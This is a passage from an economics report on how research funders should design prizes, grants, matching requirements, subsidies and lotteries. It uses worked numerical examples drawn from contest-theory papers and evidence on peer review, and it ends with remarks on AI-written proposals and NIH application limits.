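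Dubey and Sahi (2009), in *The Allocation of a Prize*, establish this pattern more generally, for any number of teams whose effort is hidden and whose output is partly random. They conclude that a funder who wants the most total output from a mixed group should usually prefer proportional shares, which also benefit most teams at the expense of a small elite. They add that proportional shares produce much more output when they do better than winner-take-all, and only slightly less when they do worse. The table doesn't fit this last claim, since winner-take-all doubles the effort of equal teams there. Their model limits how hard a team can work, which may explain the difference.

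Proportional shares require a score that shows how much better one result is than another. Funders could use a count of completed field surveys, for example, but proportional shares won't work if a panel can say only which of two proofs is better. Dividing grant money proportionally, as opposed to prize money, also spreads the funds across several teams. Where laboratories are expensive to set up, that could cost more than the extra effort is worth.

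### When nobody knows whether the problem can be solved

In many research contests, unlike those discussed so far, teams don't know whether the goal is achievable, and they learn something from each other's failures. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a funder that has a fixed prize, needs only one success and can't see effort. The funder decides how to divide the prize among successful teams and what to tell the teams during the contest.

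Halac and colleagues show that a contest with a shared prize and secret successes can beat the obvious design, a public race in which the first team to succeed takes everything and the funder announces the success at once. Making only one of these changes never helps. Sharing the prize while still announcing successes adds work only after a team has already succeeded. If the funder instead keeps successes secret but the winner still takes everything, teams fear that another team has already won.

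Suppose two teams have two years to find a vaccine for a disease. There is a 50% chance that a vaccine is possible. If it is, a team that works for a year has a 60% chance of finding it. A year's work costs 9 and the prize is 100.

In a public race, both teams work in the first year. If both fail, each knows that the other failed too, and the belief that a vaccine is possible falls from 50% to 14%. Another year's work is then worth 5.8 to each team if both continue, or 8.3 to a team that continues alone. Both values are below 9, so the teams give up. The chance of a vaccine is 42%.

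The funder could instead announce no results until the end, then divide the prize equally among the teams that succeeded. A team that failed in the first year doesn't know how its rival did, so it still puts the chance that a vaccine is possible at 29%. If a vaccine is possible, the rival has an 84% chance of succeeding within the two years. A team that succeeds gets half the prize if its rival also succeeds and all of it if not, so its success would earn it 58 on average. A second year's work is therefore worth 29% × 60% × 58, or 9.9, which is more than it costs. Both teams continue, and the chance of a vaccine rises to 49%.

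Hiding the results keeps a team from learning that its rival has failed too. The team also knows its rival may have succeeded, which would mean the problem can be solved. But that possibility encourages the team only if it can still collect part of the prize, so the funder has to share the prize.

With two teams and work that continues over time instead of in yearly steps, Halac and colleagues find a simple rule. Hidden sharing is better if

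*λw*/2 > *c*,

where *w* is the prize, *c* is the cost of working for a given time and *λ* is the rate of success when the problem is solvable. In other words, a team should be willing to go on working for half the prize if it knew that its rival had already succeeded. With *N* teams, hidden sharing is sure to be at least as good if the team would still work for a share of 1/*N*.

With many teams, the funder may do better to tell them at some point how many have succeeded. Suppose that working on a solvable problem would earn a team 60 a year on average if it kept the whole prize, and that a year's work costs 10. A team would work for a sixth of the prize but not for a seventh, so the funder should announce when six teams have succeeded and say nothing before that. This is the best design as long as an earlier success never earns less than a later one.

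In one of their examples, the problem has a 95% chance of being solvable. Hidden sharing with three teams raises the chance of success from about 93.2% to 94.8%, and a fourth team would lower it slightly. The gain is small because the teams start out confident. If they were certain the problem could be solved, there would be no bad news to hide, and a public race would be best.

A public race is also best when the teams use unrelated methods, because a team then learns nothing about its own chances from another team's failure. Hidden sharing is therefore most useful when teams rely on the same uncertain method. Splitting a budget among such teams also protects the funder least against failure.

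Silence has other drawbacks. Teams may keep working after the funder has its vaccine, and the funder can't use the vaccine openly without revealing that a team has succeeded. In a pandemic, the delay in using it would outweigh a modest gain in the chance of success. A successful team might also announce its result to scare off its rivals, but not if they would still work for a 1/*N* share, because the news would only encourage them.

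The best rules change again if the funder wants the most effort instead of one success. Ely and colleagues find that the funder should at first withhold all feedback, even about a team's own success, so that every team keeps working. Later it should tell each team as soon as it succeeds, and only teams that haven't succeeded should continue until the deadline. It should then raffle the prize among the successful teams, giving more tickets for earlier successes. This result assumes that success gets no easier as a team accumulates work. The scheme would suit a funder that values the work itself, such as one training young researchers, but a funder that needs only one vaccine would be paying for work it can't use.

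## Should the money be paid in advance or as a prize for results?

A funder that can't judge the teams' ability but expects them to work should usually pay in advance, and add a prize if the teams need a further reason to work. A prize alone best suits a team of known ability that can finance its own research.

### When only ability is hidden

Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, models one funder and one team. The team's chance of success is

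*θα*(*x*, *y*),

where *θ* is its ability, *x* its investment and *y* its effort. The funder can see the investment, such as a new laboratory, and write it into a contract, but it can't see the effort. Each makes the other more productive, since an hour's work achieves more in a better laboratory. Success also brings the team some profit or prestige, though too little to make it invest without help. The funder can offer a grant, a prize or both.

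Suppose the team needs a laboratory that costs 18. With it, an able team would succeed 60% of the time and a less able one 30%. Only the team knows which type it is, and the funder thinks each equally likely. Success is worth 20 to the team in sales and reputation, and we assume for now that effort costs nothing. The funder wants the research done whether or not the team is able.

A less able team expects to gain 6 from success, so it will build the laboratory for a grant of 12. An able team will accept the same grant. If the funder offers a prize instead, a less able team must still receive 12 on average, which requires a prize of 40. But an able team wins the prize twice as often, so it receives 24 on average. The prize therefore costs the funder 18 on average, 50% more than the grant.

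Economists call the able team's surplus an information rent. It equals the total reward for success multiplied by the gap between the two teams' chances of success, which is 30 percentage points here. With the grant, the reward is 20 and the rent is 6. With the prize, the reward is 60 and the rent is 18. For this reason, Rietzke finds that the best scheme contains no prize when hidden ability is the only problem.

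The grant has no advantage over a prize if the funder wants only an able team. A prize of 10 would attract only an able team, at an average cost of 6. A grant of 6 would also attract only an able team, at the same cost, because a less able team wouldn't put in 12 of its own money for an expected gain of 6.

### When only effort is hidden

Now suppose everybody knows the team is able, but it must work to succeed, and the work costs it 15. Its expected gain from success is only 12, so once it has the laboratory it does nothing, however large the grant. A prize of 5 raises the total reward for success from 20 to 25 and the expected gain from 12 to 15, which is just enough to cover the cost of the work.

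The funder could pay 18 for the laboratory and offer that prize of 5, or it could give no grant and offer a prize of 35. Either way, it pays 21 on average. The larger prize is better if the team can choose how hard to work, because it increases the team's expected gain from each extra hour of work. Rietzke therefore finds that a prize alone is generally best when moral hazard is the only problem.

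The exception is a team that would work as hard as it can anyway. If the work cost 5 instead of 15, the able team would do it for the 12 it expects to gain from success, and a grant of 11 would be enough. A grant can also increase effort indirectly by paying for a better laboratory, because the team then gets more from each hour of work.

### When the funder faces both problems

The table shows what the funder pays on average if it can see neither ability nor effort and wants both kinds of team to work.

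| Team's cost of effort | Grant only | Prize only | Cheapest scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 18 | Grant only |
| 5 | 17 | 25.5 | Grant only |
| 15 | Team won't work | 40.5 | Grant of 18 and prize of 30, costing 31.5 |

If the effort cost is 5, even a less able team will work, because its own expected gain is 6. The funder only has to raise the grant by 5 to cover this cost. A prize would have to rise enough to give a less able team 5 more on average, which would give an able team 10 more. A little moral hazard can thus make prizes less attractive, as Rietzke also shows in a more general setting.

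At an effort cost of 15, neither team works without a prize. The grant is still useful because it allows a smaller prize. Without the grant, the prize would have to be 90, and an able team would receive 54 on average.

Rietzke's model has no fixed budget. A fixed budget would strengthen the case for grants, because a funder must hold the whole prize in reserve in case the team succeeds. With a budget of 100 units and an effort cost of 5, the funder could give grants of 17 to five teams but promise a separate prize of 57 to only one. It could have several teams compete for a single prize, but each would be less likely to collect it and might need the promise of a larger one.

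In a revised *Push or Pull?*, Rietzke and Chen (2019) change some of these conclusions. The 2015 version treats effort as all or nothing when moral hazard is severe, and finds that abler teams should get smaller prizes. In the revision, teams can vary their effort by degrees. Less able teams may then get only a grant, but the ablest always get a prize that grows with their ability.

An extra hour of work is worth more when an able team does it. A prize for one team also raises the rent of every abler team, so a prize for the ablest team raises no other team's rent. The ablest teams may even pay an entry fee in return for a large prize. The 2015 version ruled out such fees because they are uncommon and some teams couldn't afford them.

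In one of Rietzke and Chen's examples, ability is spread evenly between 2/3 and 1, and success is worth four times as much to the funder as to the team. Teams get only a grant if their ability is below

(1 + *β*) / (1 + 5*β*),

where *β* is the percentage by which effort rises when the total reward rises by 1%. If *β* is 1/15, the cut-off is 0.8, and 40% of teams get only a grant. If *β* is above 1/7, every team that gets funding can win a prize. Grants alone are therefore enough in this example only if effort barely responds to money. They are enough for more teams if the teams care more about success themselves, if the funder values it less, or if ability is harder to judge.

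US government contracts loosely fit this pattern. Rietzke and Chen cite a study by Girth and Lopez of contracts from 2000 to 2014. About 95% of housekeeping contracts had a fixed price, which resembles a prize because the contractor is paid for the finished job. Only about 57% of space research contracts had a fixed price, while almost 28% reimbursed costs, as a grant does. Hidden ability is probably a bigger problem in space research, which could explain the difference. But space research is also riskier, so contractors may want protection against losses. Rietzke and Chen leave open which explanation is right.

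### Asking the team to add its own money

In the first example, the laboratory cost 18, of which the grant covered 12 and the team paid 6. A grant that requires the team to contribute is called a matching grant, and it can sort teams by ability.

Suppose a larger laboratory costs 30 and raises the chance of success to 80% for an able team and 40% for a less able one. The funder thinks the larger laboratory is worth buying only for an able team. If the funder paid the full cost of either laboratory, every team would ask for the larger one. Instead, the funder can offer 12 towards the smaller laboratory, with the team adding 6, or 21 towards the larger, with the team adding 9.

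| Team | Expected gain, smaller laboratory | Expected gain, larger laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 12 − 6 = 6 | 16 − 9 = 7 |
| Less able | 6 − 6 = 0 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

The more able team chooses the larger laboratory and the less able team chooses the smaller one. Rietzke finds the same pattern when ability varies by degree, with more able teams getting larger grants but also bearing more of the cost themselves.

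Many public programmes require grant recipients to pay part of a project's cost, whether or not the requirement is meant to sort applicants. Rietzke and Chen report that the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme covered 70% of costs in its grants to small and medium-sized businesses. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the Department of Energy's contractors to pay at least 20% of the cost of most research projects and at least half the cost of demonstration projects, which are closer to the market.

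There is some evidence that a voluntary contribution is a good sign. Link and Ruhm, whom Rietzke and Chen cite, studied grants that the US National Institutes of Health made to small businesses between 1992 and 2001. About half the recipients voluntarily added their own money, and these firms were significantly more likely to bring a product to market. The firms may have contributed because they knew their projects were good, but the extra money may also have helped the projects succeed.

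An able team with no money can't contribute 6 or 9, however confident it is. The grant then has to cover the whole investment, and Rietzke and Chen find that the funder may have to offer teams of different ability the same terms. A team might borrow its contribution, but a lender that can't judge the team's ability faces the same problem as the funder.

A team's contribution also depends on how much it values success, so it is a weaker sign of ability than it seems. In the example, a less able team with half the chance of success would make the same choices as an able team if it valued success at 40 rather than 20, because its expected reward would be the same. Rietzke avoids this problem by assuming that the funder knows what success is worth to the team. A real funder may not know this and could easily mistake a wealthy university's enthusiasm for ability.

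The US National Science Foundation faced a similar objection. According to Rietzke and Chen, critics feared that cost-sharing steered its grants towards researchers with more capital but less valuable projects. The foundation stopped allowing applicants to promise voluntary contributions and restricted compulsory ones. A funder could instead ask poorer teams for less, but it would have to find out what each team can afford.

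### One budget for a prize and for subsidies

When two teams compete, a grant to one also affects how hard the other works. In *Incentivizing R&D*, Fu, Lu and Lu (2012) study a sponsor that divides its budget between a prize for the winner and subsidies that make the teams more productive. They find that the sponsor should spend more on subsidies and less on the prize when the innovation is harder to achieve. According to Rietzke's summary, the sponsor should also spend more on subsidies when the teams are more unequal, and give that money to the weaker team.

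The Tullock contest between unequal teams from the previous section can illustrate this. A unit of research takes time and energy that the stronger team values at 1 and the weaker team at 3, and with a prize of 100 they produce 25 units in total. The funder could instead spend 10 of its 100 on equipment that cuts this figure by a third for one team.

If the weaker team gets the equipment, total research rises to 30, a gain of 20%. The gain would be 8% if the teams started out equal, and 26% if the weaker team's cost were six times the stronger's. The stronger team also works harder because its rival is now a bigger threat. If the stronger team gets the equipment instead, it feels safer and cuts its time and energy from 18.75 to 13.4.

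Fu and colleagues also identify conditions under which the sponsor should favour the stronger firm as a "national champion" rather than equip the weaker one. The table shows how the answer changes in the example.

| Who gets the equipment | Total research | Winner's research (average) | Total research, noisier judging | Total research, effort fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25.0 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 25.0 |
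| Weaker team | 30.0 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Stronger team | 24.5 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 34.4 |

The last column explains most of the conflict with the earlier results, which favoured the abler team. Those results depend on the assumption that a team's effort isn't affected by its rival's strength. If effort is fixed, the equipment should go to the team that produces more with it. Helping the weaker team makes sense when a closer contest makes both teams work harder. The evidence that stronger contestants ease off against weaker rivals is mixed, so a funder should have good reason to expect this effect before relying on it.

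The funder's objective matters too. If it can use only the winner's research, equipping the stronger team is slightly better even when effort responds.

The column for noisier judging assumes that a team's chance of winning depends on the square root of the research it does, so a lead counts for less. *Marginal Subsidies in Tullock Contests* finds in general that a funder who wants the most total effort should subsidise the weaker contestant if the contest is accurate enough and the stronger one if it is inaccurate enough. When judging is noisy, the weaker team already has a fair chance and needs less encouragement, so the money does more good going to the stronger team, which produces research at lower cost. A funder whose reviewers often disagree therefore has less reason to subsidise the weaker team.

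Rietzke points out that subsidies in Fu and colleagues' model are direct inputs that are useless to the team outside the project. The model's results therefore apply better to equipment or laboratory access than to cash, which a team could spend on something else.

### Teams without capital and results nobody can specify

Carnehl and colleagues give several reasons for grants, independent of these models. The simplest is that many researchers can't pay for their work in advance. Grants typically pay for laboratory equipment and for training young scientists, and a funder can direct grants to institutions with little money of their own.

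Rietzke noted in 2015 that a prize can still work for such researchers if it attracts investors who pay for the research in return for a share of the reward. In the US Department of Labor's "Pay for Success" programme, for example, private investors cover the operating costs, and the government pays only if the project achieves the agreed outcome.

But investors may be no better than the funder at judging ability. In the first example, a team might borrow 18 for its laboratory and repay the loan only if it succeeds. If investors think the two kinds of team are equally likely, they expect success 45% of the time and need a repayment of 40 to break even. An able team would then repay 24 on average for a loan of 18. The prize therefore has to be larger when teams rely on outside finance, or some able teams will stay away.

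Carnehl and colleagues also argue that grants can support work whose social value far exceeds what anyone will pay for it, as with some medical treatments. This is a stronger argument against patents than against prizes, since a funder can set a prize as high as it likes.

The argument about researchers' freedom applies more directly to prizes. It draws on a model by Aghion and colleagues in which researchers accept lower pay in exchange for choosing their own questions. Allowing this can be efficient in early research, when commercial value is most uncertain, even if some researchers pursue other directions. A prize for a particular result would push them back towards the funder's question. That is useful when the funder knows which question matters, but it may discourage unexpected discoveries.

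A prize requires the funder to describe success in advance, which is harder for "a better understanding of ageing" than for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Teams have to guess what the judges will want if the description is vague, and if it is precise but wrong, they may produce something that meets the rules but is of little use.

Even when results are easy to measure, such as the speed of a medical test or the energy a train uses, cash may not be the best reward. Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study a buyer that wants an innovation and must choose a firm to put it into practice. The firms know their own costs and the buyer doesn't, so whichever firm gets the contract earns a rent. The buyer can use that rent to reward the innovator.

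Che and colleagues find that the buyer should favour the innovator when awarding the contract if the innovation is valuable, and put the innovator at a disadvantage if the innovation is poor. The buyer should add a cash prize only when the innovation is so valuable that the contract alone isn't enough of a reward. In Chile, the authorities gave firms that had proposed two airport projects a bonus of 20% of the allowed score when they bid for the contracts, and gave a third firm 10%.

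A research funder can make the next grant the main reward for a good result, as with the trial grants discussed earlier. This saves the cost of a separate prize, but it works only if the team that had the idea is also reasonably good at the work that follows.

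## What does the competition for grants itself cost?

When a funder accepts only a few of the proposals it receives, writing the proposals can displace nearly as much research as the grants fund. A lottery among the acceptable proposals reduces that loss but leaves the funder somewhat less able to pick the best project. Whether a lottery is worthwhile depends on how much better the best projects are than the good ones, and on whether reviewers can tell them apart.

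Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey of top US universities in which faculty spent 19% of their research time on grant proposals. Another survey, of astronomers and psychologists who had applied for US federal grants, found an average of 116 hours per application. At a success rate of one in ten, that comes to 1,160 hours for each grant awarded, or about seven months of full-time work. By contrast, the German biochemist Otto Warburg applied in 1921 with the single sentence "I require 10,000 marks," according to Adda and Ottaviani in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*.

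### How writing uses up the value of a grant

A funder wants the research and has little use for the proposal. In a Tullock contest with many equal teams, the teams' total effort is worth almost as much as the reward, so if it all goes into proposals, the competition achieves very little.

Gross and Bergstrom adapt Moldovanu and Sela's contest model to this problem. Each team knows the scientific value *v* of its project, and the funder sees only the proposal. A team can make its proposal stronger by spending more time on it, which it then can't spend on research. Strong proposals are easier to write about good projects than about poor ones. The team chooses the strength that maximizes

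(*v* + *v*₀) × chance of funding − research lost to writing,

where *v*₀ is the value of anything else the grant brings the team, such as prestige or promotion.

In their main example, projects are worth between 0.25 and 1, and poor ones are more common. Suppose that reviewers rank proposals perfectly, the funder accepts 15% of them, and *v*₀ is zero. The best project that misses out is worth 0.71, and its team would give up as much as 0.71 of research to get the grant. The successful teams must therefore write proposals that this team could match only by giving up at least 0.71. A team with a project worth 0.9 can write such a proposal by giving up 0.56 of research, but if it wrote a weaker one, the excluded team could overtake it.

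If the funder accepts fewer proposals, the best excluded team has a better project and would give up more to win, so everyone who wants a grant must write a stronger proposal. The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's formulas to their example, which uses illustrative values rather than estimates from data.

| Proposals funded | Value of research per grant | Research lost to writing per grant | Net gain | Net gain if prestige is worth 0.25 |
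|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

Greater selectivity raises the value of the funded research, but the value lost to proposal writing rises faster. The prestige of winning a grant increases that loss, because teams compete harder for it even though it adds nothing to science. At a 15% success rate, prestige turns a small net gain into a net loss.

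Reviewers' mistakes help reduce the effort teams put into proposals. If a panel can't distinguish an excellent proposal from a very good one, the best teams have less reason to keep polishing. Gross and Bergstrom find that with noisy reviewing, a competition can benefit science even if it makes only one award.

### Drawing lots among acceptable proposals

Suppose the funder still funds 15% of applicants but draws them at random from the best 45%. Each team in the draw has a one-in-three chance of winning, so a place in the draw is worth a third of a grant and teams put in a third as much effort. With three such teams per grant, the research lost per grant is 0.38, the same as if the funder had accepted 45% outright. The average value of a funded project falls from 0.81 to 0.66, but the net gain rises from 0.18 to 0.28.

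The funder could instead divide its money into three times as many grants, each a third of the size, and fund the best 45% outright. If a third of the money buys a third of the research, the teams face the same stakes as in the lottery and the results are the same. Smaller grants do better if there are diminishing returns, but the lottery does better if research has a high set-up cost, because each winner still gets enough to work with.

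Gross and Bergstrom also consider sorting proposals into tiers and giving the higher tiers a better chance of funding. The results fall between those of an ordinary competition and a simple lottery.

On these numbers, a draw among all the researchers, with no proposals, would produce the highest net gain, 0.50. That result should make a funder cautious about the example, which assumes that even the worst project is worth a quarter of the best and that a draw without proposals wouldn't attract people with nothing worth funding.

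The case for a lottery also depends on how much teams want the grant. Suppose applicants count the funded research at half its value because junior staff would get much of the credit. They then do half as much proposal writing, and the ordinary competition does slightly better than the lottery, with a net gain of 0.49 compared with 0.47.

### What the writing achieves

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, competition wastes just as much effort even if writing proposals improves the projects. In the example, teams recoup a third of their effort through sharper ideas, but this leads them to put 50% more effort into their proposals, so the amount they don't recoup stays the same.

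Shorter application forms may fail for a similar reason. When Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of one of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation began asking for a short preliminary proposal first, but this didn't meaningfully reduce the total workload. Both cases fit the prediction that the value and number of grants determine how hard people work on their applications, though Gross and Bergstrom call the cases anecdotes.

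A better reply is that writing proposals helps the funder find exceptional projects. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain disappears when very few proposals succeed, but their proof assumes a limit on how good a project can be. Suppose instead that there is no limit, that a quarter of projects are worth more than 1, a ninth more than 2, a sixteenth more than 3, and so on, and that a proposal of a given strength takes every team the same effort. With perfect reviewers, a competition that funds 15% of proposals then has a net gain of 2.6 per grant, while a lottery among the best 45% has a net gain of only 1.5. This is because the effort needed to win depends on how much the excluded teams would be willing to put in, and the winners' projects are now worth far more than theirs.

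Carnehl and colleagues describe a general result by Condorelli on when a funder should put applicants through an ordeal. The answer depends on how likely a project worth at least a given amount is to be worth barely more than that amount. If this likelihood falls as the amount rises, as in the example with no upper limit, the funder should impose the ordeal and choose the best. If it rises or stays the same, similar applicants should draw lots.

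Profits from innovation are often extremely unequal, as Scherer's figures showed, which is a reason to make teams compete for grants. But reviewers can select the best projects only if they can recognize them.

### How well reviewers predict results

Li and Agha (2015) ran the largest test of whether application scores predict what a grant later produces, using records of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, they found that grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse tended to receive 15% fewer citations and lead to 14% fewer patents. The gap was largest for high-impact papers, at 19%.

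That sample included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) therefore reanalysed only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in these grants' citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

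But a score that predicts little about a single grant can still matter to a funder that makes thousands of awards and values citations. In the same data, each percentile point corresponded to 9.6 citations on average, so two groups of grants ten points apart would differ by about 96 citations per grant, compared with 128 citations for the typical grant.

Some of the link between better review scores and more citations may not reflect the reviewers' judgement. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding came to require better scores. Later grants could therefore have both better scores and more citations for unrelated reasons, although an earlier analysis of the same records found that the year of the grant made no difference.

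Studies like these can follow only the applications that won funding, which is like judging an entrance exam by the later grades of the students who passed. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that NIH institutes individually pick the few grants they fund despite worse scores, so these grants aren't typical of applications with those scores. The institutes also negotiate changes with applicants before the work starts, so the reviewers scored a different version of the project. Weak correlations among funded grants therefore don't show that the panels would do no better than chance across all applications.

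Another approach is to check whether reviewers agree with each other. Pier and colleagues (2018) examined how 43 reviewers judged the same 25 NIH applications and found no agreement about their quality. The study is smaller, but it doesn't depend on citations or other outcomes after the award.

Fang and colleagues accept that panels can spot serious flaws and perhaps the very best applications. They doubt that panels can rank the good applications in between, which most funding decisions concern. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, use this evidence to argue for a lottery among the applications that reviewers consider worth funding.

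### Why noisier reviewing attracts more applications

Many large funders must also divide their money among fields before anyone chooses projects. Panels would like more money for their own field, so they have a reason to inflate their scores. The NIH, the European Research Council (ERC) and the main Canadian agencies avoid this problem by giving each field a share in proportion to the applications it receives:

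field's budget = total budget × (field's applications / all applications).

Adda and Ottaviani show that giving every field the same success rate rewards the fields whose reviewers find it hardest to judge quality.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, a grant programme funds 30% of applications. A grant is worth 10 to each researcher and an application costs 2, so applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 20%. If reviewers choose at random, everyone has a 30% chance, so all 100 apply and the field gets 30 grants.

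Suppose the reviewers judge perfectly and every researcher knows their rank. The bottom 70 have no chance, so they don't apply. But with only 30 applications, the field is entitled to only nine grants. The next 21 researchers now have no chance either, and when they withdraw, the nine remaining applications entitle the field to about three grants. This continues until nobody applies. With a fixed budget of 30 grants, the best 30 researchers would all have applied and won.

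Reviewers in most fields judge merit imperfectly but better than chance. As their judgments become noisier, winning depends less on merit, so weaker researchers start to apply. Under the proportional rule, their applications bring more money into the field, which attracts still more applications.

The ERC provided a test in 2014, when it stopped applying the proportional formula separately within the life sciences, the physical sciences and the social sciences, and began applying one formula to all of them together. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

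Some of that shift could have happened without any change in behaviour, if social scientists had been submitting more applications for each available grant. Adda and Ottaviani therefore looked at whether noise predicted which fields gained applicants, measuring noise by how much reviewers at the Research Council of Norway had disagreed about similar proposals. A field whose noise was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.4 standard deviations in both applications and budget share. The measure comes from a different funder, but its reviewers had no stake in the ERC's reform.

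The rule gives more money to the fields where the funder spends it least effectively, while Carnehl and colleagues argue that, other things equal, those fields should get less. It also gives field representatives a reason to make reviewing less accurate, though Adda and Ottaviani note that this lowers the quality of the research funded in their field. By contrast, when two fields compete before one panel, the field with clearer standards wins most of the grants, because accurate reviewing produces more very high scores.

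A lottery also adds noise to the selection, so it should attract weaker applicants. Gross and Bergstrom assume the pool of projects is fixed, so they probably overstate how well their lottery would work.

### Exaggerated proposals

So far, this report has assumed that a stronger proposal means a better project, but applicants can also exaggerate. Suppose two teams compete for a grant worth 20 to each of them. Both know that their honest proposals would score 80 and 78. Either team can raise its score by exaggerating, at a cost of 1 per point. If the higher score wins, the teams do best to vary their exaggeration unpredictably, as in the winner-take-all contests discussed earlier. Together they spend an average of 18 on exaggeration, and the better team wins 50.5% of the time. A coin toss would pick the better team almost as often, without either team spending anything on exaggeration.

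With a gap of 15 points, the two teams spend only 5 between them, and the better one wins 78% of the time. With a gap of 20 or more, neither team finds it worthwhile to exaggerate, so the funder can trust the scores.

Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, analyse a more general case in which each applicant knows only its own merit. The best rule still mixes chance with ranking. A funder with many grants should randomize among applicants near the cut-off, where exaggeration is most tempting, and follow the ranking elsewhere. A funder with one grant and many applicants should randomize among the few at the very top, because they are almost equally good and would otherwise compete fiercely. For each group of applicants, the funder should either remove the incentive to exaggerate completely or let them compete and accept that they will exaggerate, because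 reducing exaggeration to a low level is never best.

This advice assumes that the funder cares about the effort applicants waste. A funder that cared only about choosing the highest scorer would have no reason to randomize.

### Asking for evidence

A funder can ask applicants to pay for a trial instead of relying on their claims. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas, 2026) is about how to reward the results without attracting applicants who hope to be lucky. The basic requirement is that an applicant with a worthless project should receive, on average, no more than it paid to enter.

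Suppose a drug trial costs a start-up 10, and a useless drug passes 5% of the time. If passing earns a grant of 200, a company with a useless drug wins 10 on average, which only covers the trial, so it has nothing to gain by entering. If the grant is 1,000, it wins 50 on average and will enter. To deter it, the funder has to make the test strict enough that a useless drug passes only 1% of the time. Larger awards therefore need stricter tests, unless applicants pay more to take part.

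With a fixed budget, an able team with good evidence may still not find it worthwhile to enter, because a rival with even stronger evidence can take nearly all the money. Chugg and colleagues deal with this by limiting how much any team's evidence counts.

In their model, an applicant decides only whether to enter, and can't improve its project. Stricter tests may do harm when applicants can improve their projects. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2021), in *A Model of Challenge Funds*, assume that applicants start with ideas of varying promise, choose how much to invest in developing them, and care only about getting the grant. The table shows what share of all applicants end up with a funded project that works.

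| Applicants the funder can support | No test | Test that reveals which projects will work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 67% | 38% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% | 25% |

Without a test, the funder chooses the proposals most likely to succeed. If it can support half the teams, a team needs a 71% chance of success to be sure of a grant, and half of them prepare enough to reach it. With a perfect test, a team gets money only if its project works, so extra preparation improves its chances but doesn't guarantee a grant. The teams prepare less, and only a quarter of the projects work. The test is useful when money is scarce, because the funder spends it only on projects that work.

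In the same model, a larger budget can reduce the number of successes. Without a test, this happens when the share of applicants supported rises from 67% to 80%, because grants become so easy to get that teams put less into their projects.

### Where to use a lottery

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation, Science Foundation Ireland and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used lotteries. Most funders that use lotteries set a minimum standard and draw at random from all proposals that meet it, so a proposal that barely qualifies can beat one that is clearly better. Li and Qiu's results also favour a narrower draw when there are many grants, in which the funder supports the clear winners outright and randomizes only around the cut-off.

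Carnehl and colleagues describe another design, by Ben-Porath and co-authors, for a funder that can check applicants' claims but finds this expensive. Similar applicants compete for one grant, and the funder asks each how good its project is. If any claim exceeds a set threshold, the funder checks only the highest one and awards that applicant the grant if the claim is true. If no claim exceeds the threshold, the funder holds a lottery among all the applicants without checking anything. Applicants have no reason to lie, because a false claim high enough to matter would be found out. The more a check costs, the higher the threshold should be, and the more often a lottery decides.

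This lottery chooses among ordinary projects, whereas the draws that funders actually hold can pass over an exceptional one.

There is still little evidence on how much time lotteries save. In 2019, Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that had compared the efficiency of lotteries with that of ordinary competitions. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites an evaluation of a German programme that held its lottery before peer review. The lottery was associated with a higher share of women and a lower estimated cost. Drawing lots first saves reviewers' time because they read fewer proposals, but it saves applicants' time only if they can enter the draw without writing a full proposal.

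### AI-written proposals and application limits

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, software that writes proposals doesn't save any research time. If everybody can write an equally strong proposal in half the time, everybody writes a stronger one and spends as long on it as before.

The loss grows if AI helps teams with weak ideas more than those with good ones. If AI made it equally easy to write a strong proposal about any project, teams with better projects would lose their advantage in writing. With 15% of proposals funded, the research lost per grant would then rise from 0.63 to 0.71, and the net gain would fall from 0.18 to 0.10.

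Proposals that are easier to write also weaken self-selection. In the earlier example, a researcher needed a 20% chance of winning a grant worth 10 to justify an application that cost 2. If the application costs 0.2, a 2% chance is enough. The funder then receives many more weak proposals, and its reviewers have to read them.

In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications per researcher in a calendar year, starting that September. It also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. The NIH can enforce the cap by counting applications, but the AI rule is hard to enforce if reviewers can't tell who wrote the text.

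A limit restores a deterrent to weak applications without requiring anyone to write more, because each one uses up an attempt. But it affects only researchers who would otherwise exceed it. If most apply once or twice a year, a limit of six stops a few people from submitting very many applications and leaves everybody else's incentives unchanged.

The ERC has a stricter rule for some of its grants, which bars applicants rejected at an early stage from applying for the same grant again for two years. Suppose a researcher has a weak idea this year, with a 5% chance of winning a grant worth 100, and expects to have a better one next year, with a 30% chance. Each application costs 2. Without the rule, applying now is worth 3 on average. With the rule, a rejection would also prevent the researcher from applying next year, when an application would be worth 28 on average, so it is better to wait.

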